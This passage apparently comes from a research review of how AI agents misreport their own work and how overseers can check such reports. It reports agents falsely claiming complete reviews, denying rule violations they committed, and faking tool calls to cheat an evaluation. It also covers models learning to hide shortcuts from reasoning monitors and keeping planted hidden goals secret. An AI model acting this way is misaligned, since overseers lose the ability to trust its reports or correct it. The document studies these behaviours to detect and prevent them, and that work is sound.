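Required status reports can also be wrong in the other direction. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) told agents in τ²-bench to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They checked the tags against the simulated environment. Of the eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks, four usually left the tag out. The other seven included it at least 93% of the time, but some often chose the wrong one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right about 90% of the time or more before they acted, and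 87 to 89% of the time after the task was complete. Between their first action and the task's completion, they were right only 6 to 12% of the time.

Most of the wrong tags understated progress. For the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82 to 90% of the incorrect tags at that stage named one the task had already passed. GPT-6 Astra chose the right tag every time partway through, but only 48.1% of the time once the task was finished. (It had also wrapped its replies in JSON, so the strict parser gave it a score of zero until the researchers removed the wrapper.)

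The meaning of a status also depends on the situation. In separate scripted tasks, false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The agents may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was over, even though the whole task was not. A clearer definition of the field might prevent this.

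These scripted tasks also include a rare comparison between prose and structured status reports. When a report was due, nine models met a requirement to write a status sentence 43.7% of the time and a requirement to give a machine-readable report 57.4% of the time. Neither kind of report was reliable enough to use for deciding when an agent should stop.

### Why the simulated bank found few false claims

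*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) provides the main evidence against widespread overclaiming. Four open-weight models handled 3,120 conversations with customers of a simulated bank, under rules based on European consumer and banking law. Huyut's software searched for messages in which the agent explicitly claimed an action it hadn't taken, and found them in 0.1% of conversations.

| Source | What counts as misreporting | Out of | Rate |
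|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a complete review | All file reviews | 35.9% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim or undisclosed gap | Incomplete file reviews | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Reports from real coding sessions | 37.24% |
| Advani | Status of "success" | Failed app tasks with a status | 75.8% |
| Huyut | Explicit claim of an action not taken | All banking conversations | 0.1% |
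| Huyut | Denial of an action taken | Banking conversations that broke a rule | 26.1% |

The gap is partly due to different definitions. Huyut's check didn't cover omissions, and its rate is a share of all conversations, not just those where something went wrong. But the closest comparison, which counts explicit false claims across all runs, still gives 35.9% for the file reviews and 0.1% for the bank.

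The tasks probably matter more. When a customer asks for something like a fee refund, the agent can grant it with a few tool calls that always succeed, so doing the work takes hardly more effort than claiming to have done it. But an agent asked to review 519 documents needs far longer to read them all than to write that it has.

The agents also had less reason to claim actions they hadn't taken. In many of the cases, the right response was to refuse, so an agent could look competent by appearing to have followed the rule. When the agents did misreport, they often made it look as if they had followed it. In 26.1% of the 287 conversations where an agent broke a rule, two judge models agreed that it had denied the action it had just taken. Typically, the agent cancelled a loan after the 14-day limit and then told the customer that it couldn't cancel because the deadline had passed. These denials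 occurred in about 2.4% of all the conversations, far more often than false claims of completion.

Some of the denials seem to result from the order in which the model wrote its reply. Denials were most common, at 41.3% of violations, in a setup where the model wrote its actions and then its message to the customer in one structured reply. In several cases, the model noticed its error with the dates while writing the message and corrected itself there, but the list of actions already included the cancellation. The correction came too late, as it can when a model gives its answer before its reasoning. Asking for the date calculation before the actions might have helped, though Huyut didn't test this.

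The conversations may also have encouraged denials, so the exact rate is uncertain. Huyut scripted the customer's second message in advance, and in these cases the customer asked for an exception as if the agent had already refused. Still, a compliance officer who read only the conversations would have recorded correct refusals where the log showed violations.

### Did training teach agents to look successful?

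Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents overclaim because training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final response and gives the whole run one score, a confident claim to have read everything may score higher than an honest account of a partial review. An agent can earn that score on easy tasks by doing the work, but long tasks take more effort to complete and no more effort to claim as complete.

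This could happen even if no grader was ever fooled. If the training tasks were short enough that the model always did what it reported, then learning to finish the work and learning to report that the work is finished would have earned the same rewards. Training would not have favored the first over the second, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks.

Some evidence supports this account. OpenAI said its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It has since trained models to admit failure, but the GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of the file reviews they didn't complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, found that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks. The low rate of overclaiming in the bank also fits this account, since the work there was easy.

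Carelessness doesn't explain these false claims well. An agent might lose track of a few files, but it is unlikely to open one proof out of 240 and think it has read them all. If agents were losing track, false claims would be most common among those that had missed only a few files. Instead, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

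Agents may be careless in a different way that is harder to rule out, writing the report that usually follows such a task without checking it against what they did. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and said it had checked the proof line by line. The model had only one short file to read, so it had little work to avoid. It seems to have described the proof it expected instead of the one it was given.

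Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found something similar in real sessions. The further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log. But part of this trend is built into the measure, because a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log when the log contains every planned step in order.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, mostly small or older ones, a folder of records from a simulated public service. When the prompt left the agents free to decide what to do, they read the records in 96.9% of runs. When it asked them to write a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%. The results don't show why. The agents may have learned that producing a document is what earns a reward, or they may just not have looked. Some may also have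 thought that a list of file names was enough.

The understated progress tags and some of the bank's denials look more like confusion than self-promotion. But in at least one case, carelessness isn't a plausible explanation. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The incident shows that agents can deliberately try to look successful, but it doesn't explain ordinary false claims in code reviews.

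An experiment could help distinguish carelessness from dishonesty. Just before the agent writes its report, the software could show it a list of the files it hasn't opened. An agent that had merely lost track should then disclose the gap or read the files. If it still claimed a complete review, carelessness would be a much less likely explanation. Telling the agent that someone will compare its report with the log would be less informative, because the warning could make both careless and dishonest agents more careful.

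Researchers could also count how often agents understate their work, not only how often they overstate it. A careless agent should sometimes report a gap even when it has read everything, whereas an agent trying to look successful would have no reason to. OverclaimBench can't detect these understatements because it classifies any run that touches every file as "complete", whatever the agent says.

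Neither test would show that training was the cause. To show that, researchers would have to examine the graders. Yang and colleagues propose writing three reports on the same finished piece of work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, and having an evaluator score them. If the graders used in training scored the overstated report highest, training would be rewarding overstatement. Researchers could then train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that reads only the final report and one with a grader that also reads the log. If the first copy made more false claims on new tasks, that would be direct evidence that the reward had caused them.

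## What happens when a section is itself rewarded or penalised?

If agents overclaim because confident reports score well in training, one remedy is to reward honest reports instead. But GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole response, so a reward meant for the report also affects the answer, and vice versa.

### One score for two sections

Suppose a model responds to the same task four times, each time with an answer and a report on its work. A right answer and an honest report each earn 1 point. The developer can add the points and calculate one advantage for the whole response, or calculate a separate advantage for each section by comparing its points only with those the same section earned in the other responses.

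| Response | Total reward | Shared advantage | Answer's own advantage | Report's own advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, false report | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Right answer, honest report | 2 | +1.41 | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong answer, false report | 0 | −1.41 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, honest report | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

When the answer and the report share one advantage, training doesn't reward an honest report of a wrong answer or penalise a false report of a right one. Giving each its own advantage makes honest reports more probable and false reports less probable, whether the answer is right or wrong.

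A shared advantage can even reward a false report and penalise an honest one. If a right answer earns 2 points instead of 1, the false report on a right answer gets +0.45 and the honest report on a wrong answer gets −0.45. Over many groups, training would still favour honesty, because a false report on a wrong answer gets −1.34. But the model would need more examples to learn this, since the scores for the answers add noise.

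Adding the rewards together also lets the model improve its report's score by changing its answer, and more examples don't help with this. An agent that opens no files can easily write an honest report saying so. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, found a version of this problem when they trained models to solve maths problems and then state their confidence. The reward for the confidence figure was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, so a wrong answer given with 0.95 confidence scored ln 0.05, or about −3. When they added this to the reward for correctness, the model often learned to refuse to answer. In one response it wrote "Unable to determine" and gave a confidence of 0.001.

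A short calculation shows why refusing was attractive. If the model has a chance p of being right and states that chance honestly, its average reward is:

expected reward = p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If the model has a 50% chance of being right, this comes to −0.19. A refusal with a confidence of 0.001 scores about −0.001, so refusing scores higher unless the model has at least a 65% chance of being right. RLCR avoids the problem by adding a squared error instead of a logarithm, which keeps the average reward for an honest confidence figure from falling below zero. But a developer who adds rewards together has to check each combination for this kind of problem.

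### Separate scores in practice

Pavlenko and colleagues propose blockwise advantage estimation, which gives the answer only the correctness reward and the confidence section only the confidence reward, so refusing does not raise the answer's reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with the same logarithmic reward showed no sign of the refusal problem and reached 76.7% on MATH500. Required sections make separate rewards possible because they let the training software identify where each section begins and ends.

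Unlike the calculation in the table, the method subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the four reports would get advantages of −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. CREDO, the confidence method from Fan and colleagues, does divide by it and would give the reports exactly −1, +1, −1 and +1. CREDO took this approach from DCPO.

Pavlenko and colleagues also found that it matters which responses the trainer compares. Suppose half of a group's answers are right and the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Under a squared-error reward, the confidence section scores −0.09 after a right answer and −0.49 after a wrong one. If the trainer compares each score with the whole group's, the section gets an advantage of +0.20 or −0.20, depending only on whether the answer was right. Their preferred version compares confidence sections that follow right answers only with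 each other, and does the same for wrong answers. All the advantages are then zero, as they should be when every response states the same confidence.

To check this, they took 100 maths problems and had a model write the confidence section 32 times after the same answer, which gave a good estimate of the expected reward at that point. Comparing like with like came closest to that estimate and also did better in most of the training runs. The table shows accuracy and calibration error on MATH500 for three Qwen2.5 models.

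| Model | RLCR (one combined reward) | Separate, compared with similar answers | Separate, compared with the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B-Instruct | 68.7%, 0.059 | 67.9%, 0.030 | 66.4%, 0.069 |
| 7B base | 75.0%, 0.043 | 75.1%, 0.032 | 72.7%, 0.020 |
| 7B-Instruct | 78.6%, 0.031 | 77.3%, 0.040 | 76.6%, 0.032 |

The preferred version roughly matched RLCR, with mixed results on harder competition problems. The simpler comparison with the whole group gave the lowest accuracy for every model. On GSM8K, the 7B-Instruct model trained this way got 82.4% of answers right, compared with 89.8% for RLCR, and had about four times RLCR's calibration error. So the main benefit of separate scores in these experiments is that the developer can choose a reward for each section without balancing them in one formula.

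The preferred version needs enough right and wrong answers in each group. If only one answer in a group is wrong, the trainer can compare that answer's confidence section only with itself, so the advantage is zero. Pavlenko and colleagues used groups of 32 responses.

None of these experiments rewarded honest work reports. Rewarding them would take the same arithmetic, but the developer would need a grader that could tell which reports were honest, whereas they can score a confidence figure with only an answer key.

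### A penalty on the reasoning

Separate advantages keep each reward with its own section, but some sections may be better left unrewarded. Suppose a grader penalises shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and detects them partly by reading the model's reasoning. If two responses take the same shortcut and only one mentions it in its reasoning, that one scores lower. Training then favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it, unless the grader can also detect it in the solution.

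Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and not part of any production model. During training, the model used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often. But features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

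The 61% figure makes the change in openness look larger than it probably was. If the 26% is treated as a rise in the number of shortcuts, a model that took 100 at the start would have taken 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. On that estimate, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but it used fewer telltale words or stopped discussing shortcuts it didn't take. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

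In a comparable run after Google stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it is only one small comparison. The effect may also depend on how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini models generally have more of this control than OpenAI's, so the same mistake might do less damage in models with less control.

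Google gives this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, had already warned developers that their own training decisions could leave them unable to monitor reasoning, and urged them to take this into account.

Penalising only the final output isn't entirely safe either. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, researchers penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated in a particular way. The model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too, even when that information was relevant to completing the task.

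One possible reason is that the output and the reasoning share an advantage, so a penalty for the output also makes the reasoning before it less probable. Separate advantages would remove that cause, but they might not remove the whole effect, because the same weights produce both texts and a habit of leaving something out of one may carry over to the other. Similarly, if a developer penalises agents for admitting in their work reports that they skipped files, their reasoning might stop mentioning the skipped files too.

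### Teaching a model to admit its mistakes

Developers can also teach honest reporting by example, without a reward. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a school-level question, correctly in half of them and incorrectly in the rest. When asked afterwards whether its answer was true, it replied honestly.

They then gave the model long tasks with a second, hidden goal in its instructions. In one, it had to arrange travel for visitors while booking only American Airlines flights, even though these cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside email address. The researchers told the model to keep the hidden goal confidential, and afterwards asked whether it had one.

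The trained model nearly always admitted to having a hidden goal, while the untrained model always denied it. When the trained model had no hidden goal, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. In three of the four tasks, it revealed just as much when the researchers gave it an innocent cover story that it could confess to instead.

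The training changed the model's reports without changing its behaviour. The model completed its hidden goals about as often as before, and a monitor reading its work was no better at noticing them. The admission therefore gave an overseer new information about what the model had been told to do, but not about whether it had succeeded.

The false answers in the training data were essential. When Li and colleagues put the same false answers in the conversation but trained the model only on the admissions, it no longer revealed any details of its hidden goals. GPT-4.1 already admitted such mistakes about 99% of the time, so training on the admissions alone had little to correct. Training it to give false answers, without the admissions, lowered that rate to 72%. The combined training therefore both created a tendency to be dishonest about mistakes and corrected it. If this explanation is right,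 a developer who wants honest work reports should train on tasks where the agent would otherwise misreport. An agent that already reports truthfully on a twelve-file review would learn little from training on more such reports.

The effect also depended largely on whether the admissions matched what the model believed. Li and colleagues repeated the training with very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 always gave the same wrong answer. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data correctly labelled that answer false, contradicting the model's belief. Much of it returned when the data labelled the answer true. So a grader that punishes an agent for an honest mistake may weaken the habit it is meant to teach.

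This control is important because other kinds of training can look like honesty training. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained models with either true or false labels and then tested them on unrelated questions, including some about subjects that the Chinese government censors. The models' answers changed in the same way whether the labels were true or false.

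The form of the questions also mattered. Li and colleagues got the most information by first asking a multiple-choice question about whether the model had a hidden goal, then asking open questions. When they dropped the multiple-choice question and asked more openly, the model more often denied having a hidden goal or refused to answer. They suggest that a model that has given an honest answer in a narrow format tends to stick to it. This is some of the most direct evidence that a restricted format can make a report more informative, although the questions were asked after the task and were not a required section of the model's output.

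After the training, the model followed the developer's instructions over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of its apparent honesty could therefore be disobedience, because admitting a hidden goal meant disobeying an instruction to keep it secret. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. They also caution that a model might be less able to describe a goal it had picked up in training than one written in its instructions.

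Two attempts to reduce the side effects had drawbacks. *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, a follow-up, changed the source of the wrong answers in the training data, which removed a side effect of the original method but made the training less effective. Li and colleagues left the working model alone and questioned a trained copy about the record of that model's work. The copy detected hidden goals nearly as well but recovered fewer details, and the cover story fooled it more often.

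### A section reserved for honesty

Developers can also reward a section only for honesty and hide it from the grader that scores the rest of the response, so that the model never has a reason to fill it in dishonestly. An agent could then admit in this section that it had skipped three files without lowering the score for its review.

This works only if the model can draw on everything it knows when writing the section, without carrying over its tendency to mislead. If the agent knows that it skipped the files and hides this in its main report, it should still disclose it in the honest-only section.

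Wang and colleagues tested the idea at Anthropic and published the results on the company's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2025. They first tried general honesty training, in which the model learns to report truthfully on its own dishonest answers in the ordinary conversation format. Across five settings outside the training data, the average rate of honest answers rose from 27% to 52%. In three of those settings, researchers had deliberately trained the models to lie about subjects unrelated to the honesty training. Adding certain prompts raised the average rate to 65%, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*.

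The researchers then tried to train the model to write a special section, marked with its own tags, that would be more honest than the rest of the output. In one version, the section had a distinctive style, so that the model would be less likely to treat it as part of its normal answer. In another, they trained the model to respond to the same question with a lie in its normal answer and the truth in the special section, so that it would learn to keep the two apart.

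None of these versions did better than general honesty training with the tags added only when asking the question. The special section contained the same lies as the normal answers, even though the researchers had trained that section only to be honest. So a section's name and honest training don't yet make its content trustworthy. A developer may get more from general honesty training, with or without a dedicated section.

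The idea could still work, because reasoning models already have a section that behaves somewhat like this. In their thinking text, they often write openly about a plan to cheat, then conceal it in their answer, probably because leaving it out of the thinking text has never earned them a higher reward. Google's accidental penalty supports this explanation, since the model became less open once its reasoning affected its score.

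Models can also learn to write as different characters that share the same knowledge but behave differently, so a character that always reports honestly should be possible in principle. The Anthropic experiments relied on fine-tuning, but longer reinforcement learning across many kinds of task, with a section reserved for honest reporting, might teach the model to separate that section from the rest of its output.

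To find out whether the section itself adds anything, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same honest admissions. One copy would write them in the section, and the other would give them as ordinary replies to a follow-up question. Researchers would then test both copies on tasks where an untrained model lies. If the copy with the section was no more honest than the other, any improvement would have come from the honesty training rather than from the section.

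## How can an overseer check that a section's content is true?

Training hasn't yet produced a section that an overseer can trust without checking, so the overseer needs to compare its claims with records. For a work report, these are usually the log and the final state of whatever the agent worked on, such as files or account data. In 2026, several research groups built programs that make this comparison. The programs catch many false statements that a judge reading only the report would miss, but they can't verify claims that the records don't cover.

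### From a report to a list of claims

In a record check, the overseer first splits the report into claims that can be true or false separately. "I read all twelve files, and the only serious fault is in file 4" contains one claim about what the agent did and another about the code, and the overseer can check only the first against the log.

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du et al., 2026) proposes storing each claim as a separate record, with its own link to evidence and verification result. In the paper's example, an agent writes in a draft paper that a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The claim's record links to a row in the experiment log, and a program compares the two figures and marks the claim unsupported if they differ. A reviewer can then list every unsupported claim without reading the whole log. Yin and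 colleagues haven't tested the scheme.

The next step is to link each claim to the event, file or stored value that should support it. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Sauron that does this. Sauron grades an agent's work against a list of criteria instead of checking its report sentence by sentence, but the same steps would work for a report. An investigator model searches the log and the final state and proposes claims about the run. It must give each claim one of twelve evidence types and a locator that points to exactly where the evidence should be. Software fetches whatever is there and rejects the claim if it finds nothing. The evidence type then helps determine how to test the claim. The table applies some of the types to the twelve-file review.

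| Claim | Evidence type | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened file 7 | Tool call present | Software looks for a successful read of file 7 at the cited event |
| The agent never called the test tool | Tool call absent | Software goes through every recorded call |
| The agent read file 4 before it reported the fault | Order of events | Software compares the positions of the two events |
| The time limit in the settings is 30 seconds | Stored value | Software compares the claimed value with the stored one |
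| File 4 retries a payment without checking whether the first attempt succeeded | Content of a file | A model compares the claim with the cited lines |
| The agent reported fixing file 4, but the file is unchanged | Conflict between log and final state | A model compares the claim with evidence from both |

The model that handles the last two claims receives only the claim and the cited content, so the investigator's earlier reasoning doesn't bias it. If it rejects a claim, the investigator gets the reason and can try again. Sauron normally accepts a verdict only when verified claims support it, and it saves a receipt of the evidence so a person can retrace the decision.

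Claims that something never happened, or that something is true of a whole set, need more evidence than claims about a single event. A search that finds nothing shows that something never happened only if it covered every record. One read event is enough to support "I read file 7", but "I read all twelve files" needs a read event for each file.

In one task, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent replied only that it had updated the report, although its log contained 51 events. The saved report listed Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Someone who read only the reply or only the saved report couldn't have found the error.

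### Planted faults and real ones

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 recorded tasks in which an agent worked as a personal assistant, with human judgments on 2,586 criteria. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are faults) and recall (the share of faults that the check flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

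F1 is 1 if a check finds every fault and raises no false alarms. Sauron scored an F1 of 0.96 using GPT-5.6 Sol. The strongest competing system scored 0.92 and cost more, and a judge that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65.

In a second test, the researchers made 637 pairs of recorded runs, with a planted fault in one run of each pair. For example, they deleted a tool call from the log or added a claim about something the agent never did. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the fault-free runs. The judge that had read only the final response did much better when the researchers put the full log in its prompt, but it caught only 84% of the faults and wrongly flagged 13% of the fault-free runs.

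Much of Sauron's accuracy came from access to the log, without which F1 fell by 0.15. When the researchers stopped verifying the investigator's claims, F1 fell by only 0.03 and the cost fell by 40%. Sending the exact claims to the model instead of testing them with software made no measurable difference, partly because such claims were rare. The reason to test claims with software is therefore less for accuracy than for robustness, because persuasive text has no effect on the tests. Sanayei and colleagues warn that an agent could write text meant to sway a model that checks its work.

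Sauron scored lower on TRAIL, a set of 148 agent logs in which annotators had marked 841 real errors. Its F1 was 0.53 on one part and 0.68 on the other, though it did better than two other judges. TRAIL is a harder test because Sauron has to sort errors into 21 categories and has no final state to inspect. Even so, an overseer shouldn't expect to catch 97% of errors in ordinary use.

### Letting the software list the files

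In the twelve-file review, the agent lists twelve files, but according to the log it opened nine. The simplest remedy is to have the software that runs the agent fill in the field instead, because that software carries out the agent's requests to open files.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to stop the model from forging such records. When the model requests a tool call, the software makes the call and writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a key that the model never sees. Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed responses, two-thirds of which contained planted errors. Checking claims against the receipts caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses, and took 12 milliseconds.

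When the software fills in the field, the agent can no longer falsely list twelve files. The field shows nine names, and the overseer can find the missing three by comparing it with the original assignment. This works only because the overseer already has a list of what should be there. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), which examines the evidence behind agent evaluations, sets the same requirement for any check meant to reveal omissions. If the software also records line numbers, the overseer can catch a false claim to have read file 7 in full when the tool returned only 200 of its 900 lines. The overseer could also spot a finding about a file that the agent never opened.

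But the log shows only that the text reached the model. The agent may have opened file 9 and misunderstood it, just as agents in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues sometimes missed defects after reading all the evidence. Basu adds that a receipt can't reveal a subtly misleading paraphrase or flawed reasoning, and that it is valid even if the tool returned wrong data.

Taking the field away from the agent also means the overseer never sees it falsely list twelve files, which would have been a warning about the rest of its report. The agent may still make the false claim in its findings. An overseer could ask for the agent's list as well as the software's, and read the findings more carefully whenever the two differ. None of these studies tested this.

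### When the log is incomplete

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) recommends judging a claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. One unread file contradicts the claim "I read all twelve files". Supporting it requires a record that would have shown any file the agent skipped.

Even the contradiction depends on a complete log. A missing read event shows that the agent skipped file 7 only if the log covers every way the agent could have opened it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), a system for tracing coding sessions, keeps a copy of the full transcript because the hooks that record events as they happen may miss some tool calls.

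Who writes the log also matters. Some developers protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that later edits can be detected. But a hash chain doesn't reveal events that were never logged. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications in a log kept by the agent's own software. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28. For the file review, the file server could keep its own list of the files it sent, which would be especially useful if the agent can change the software it runs on.

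Genuine evidence can be linked to the wrong claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a valid citation and a valid log may belong to different claims, runs or versions of a source. For example, Monday's log could seem to support Tuesday's report. They propose a receipt that ties the claim to the steps that produced it, the exact source passage, and the version of the source that the agent saw.

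### A detector for false claims in real reports

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to check coding agents' reports. It splits a report into claims, compares each claim with the log up to that point, and returns a verdict with the evidence and a reason. Its instructions draw on the researchers' own categories of error.

Yang and colleagues compared this method with simply asking the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report. Both approaches used the same reports and logs. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports written during ordinary work.

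| | Precision on false claims | Recall on false claims | F1 on false claims | F1 on true claims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 88.91% | 97.21% | 93.06% |
| Plain request | 78.75% | 59.71% | 67.92% | 92.93% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores with equal weight, so a detector can't score well by calling every claim true, even though about four-fifths of them are. The 12.64-point difference is well beyond what chance would explain (95% confidence interval 9.71 to 15.49). Most of the difference comes from recall, since the plain request missed about 40% of the false claims and FaithDetector missed 13%.

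In one report, an agent wrote that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, but the plain request didn't. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the log didn't show that the file existed. The annotators had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

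The model and the evidence were the same, so the improvement must come from the procedure, which changed several things at once. FaithDetector had guidance on what errors to look for, and it had to judge each claim it identified. The plain request set no response format, so a model that named the three worst problems and stopped would count as having missed the rest. Yang and colleagues say the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their error categories. Asking for a verdict on every claim without giving the categories would help separate their effect from that of judging each claim. It would also test whether a monitor is more accurate when its own output has a required structure.

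The labels may slightly favour FaithDetector because the same researchers wrote the labels and designed the detector. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two may share errors.

### When the monitor has the evidence but misjudges it

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies which of an agent's decisions a user should check, a harder question than whether a report is true. Its method organizes the evidence from a code repository or a long log into a graph of related actions before a monitor reads it. This improved most results across eight models.

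They also measured false alarms on 100 real coding sessions, half of which contained a decision that the user should have had a chance to check. With the graph, Kimi K3 flagged 58% of the sessions with such a decision and 30% of those without one. Without the graph, it flagged 50% and 40%. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% and 84% even with the graph, so its warnings barely helped identify the sessions that contained such a decision.

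Sun and colleagues traced where three of the monitors had gone wrong. In two tests on code repositories, the monitors had the relevant evidence in 69 to 81% of their failures. In the coding sessions, they had it in all of them. A monitor can therefore find the right log entries and still reach the wrong conclusion. Automated judges can also give credit to confident statements of success.

One of their case studies shows why a log entry can need interpretation. An agent ran four checks on its connection to an online service, and when all four passed, it reported the connection as verified. But the software had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. When the researchers ran the task again with their review system, the agent noticed the reused response and reported that it had not verified the live connection. They ran the task only once with the review system and once without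 it.

LEDGER leaves the judgment to a person, but draws a graph that links each final claim to the actions, files and tests behind it. In one session, an agent added a function to a software library and reported that its tests passed. The graph showed that the first test run covered only the main behaviour, and that the agent later added a check for missing inputs and tested it separately. A reviewer could therefore see how much the passing tests supported. Kim and colleagues present two such case studies but didn't measure accuracy or time saved. Software copies the log entries, but a model infers the links between them and can get them wrong, so Kim and colleagues treat the graph as an aid to review.

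Missing evidence is especially hard for a model to recognise. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, gave a model 2,335 written claims, each with a packet of evidence, and had it choose one of four verdicts for each. The model chose correctly for 67.6% of the claims. Its F1 was 0.792 for contradicted claims and 0.725 for supported ones, but 0.599 when the evidence was missing and 0.289 when it was mixed. The model sent 88.5% of the problem claims back for review, along with 295 of the 900 supported ones.

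These claims came from fact-checking datasets, not from agents' reports. A log makes some cases of missing evidence easier to detect. For example, software can confirm that the log contains no read event for file 7, but deciding that a passage fails to establish a claim takes interpretation.

### How many flags are right?

How useful a check is also depends on how common false reports are. Suppose a check catches 90% of false reports and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The table shows its results on 10,000 reports if 37% or only 2% of them are false. The 37% is about the share that Yang and colleagues found in real coding sessions.

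| | 37% false | 2% false |
|---|---|---|
| False reports flagged | 3,330 of 3,700 | 180 of 200 |
| True reports flagged | 315 of 6,300 | 490 of 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 27% |
| False reports among those that pass | 5.8% | 0.2% |

The check is equally accurate in both cases, but when false reports are rare, nearly three out of four flags are wrong. An overseer who investigates fifty flags and finds that most of the reports were true may stop investigating. Even with the rates that Sauron achieved on planted faults, 97% detection and 2% false alarms, half of the flags would be wrong if 2% of reports were false.

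A second check on the flagged reports can help. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, 87% of the reports that both checks flag will be false, though they will both flag only 81% of all false reports. But two models reading the same log will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

The overseer also needs to know whether an error rate applies to claims or to reports. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 2.2% of true claims, and the reports in its test had about six claims each. If its mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one claim in about 13% of six-claim reports that were entirely true.

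### Cost and claims that no log can settle

Mechanical tests are cheap enough to run on every report, but checks by a model cost more. The judge Sauron cost about $3 per personal-assistant task, with an average of 26 criteria per task. On TRAIL, it cost around two to three times as much as the other judges using the same model, because ruling out a type of error can require examining the whole log. A claim that nothing else is wrong is therefore among the most expensive to check. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on the claims that determine what they accept, merge or deploy.

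More checking can't settle a claim if the necessary records don't exist. Yang and colleagues couldn't classify 56 of the 395 claims (14%) in their study of disputed reports because the records didn't show what state the work had been in. FaithDetector's score also leaves out claims that the annotators couldn't resolve.

Other claims are about things that no log records. Zhao gives the example of a person who approves an agent's email. The log can show that someone using that person's account approved it, but not what the person understood. In the file review, the log can't show that the agent considered file 9 carefully. It also can't show why the agent flagged file 4, which would take a causal test to find out. Another reviewer can disprove the claim that there are no other serious faults by finding one, but no record of the agent's actions can prove it.

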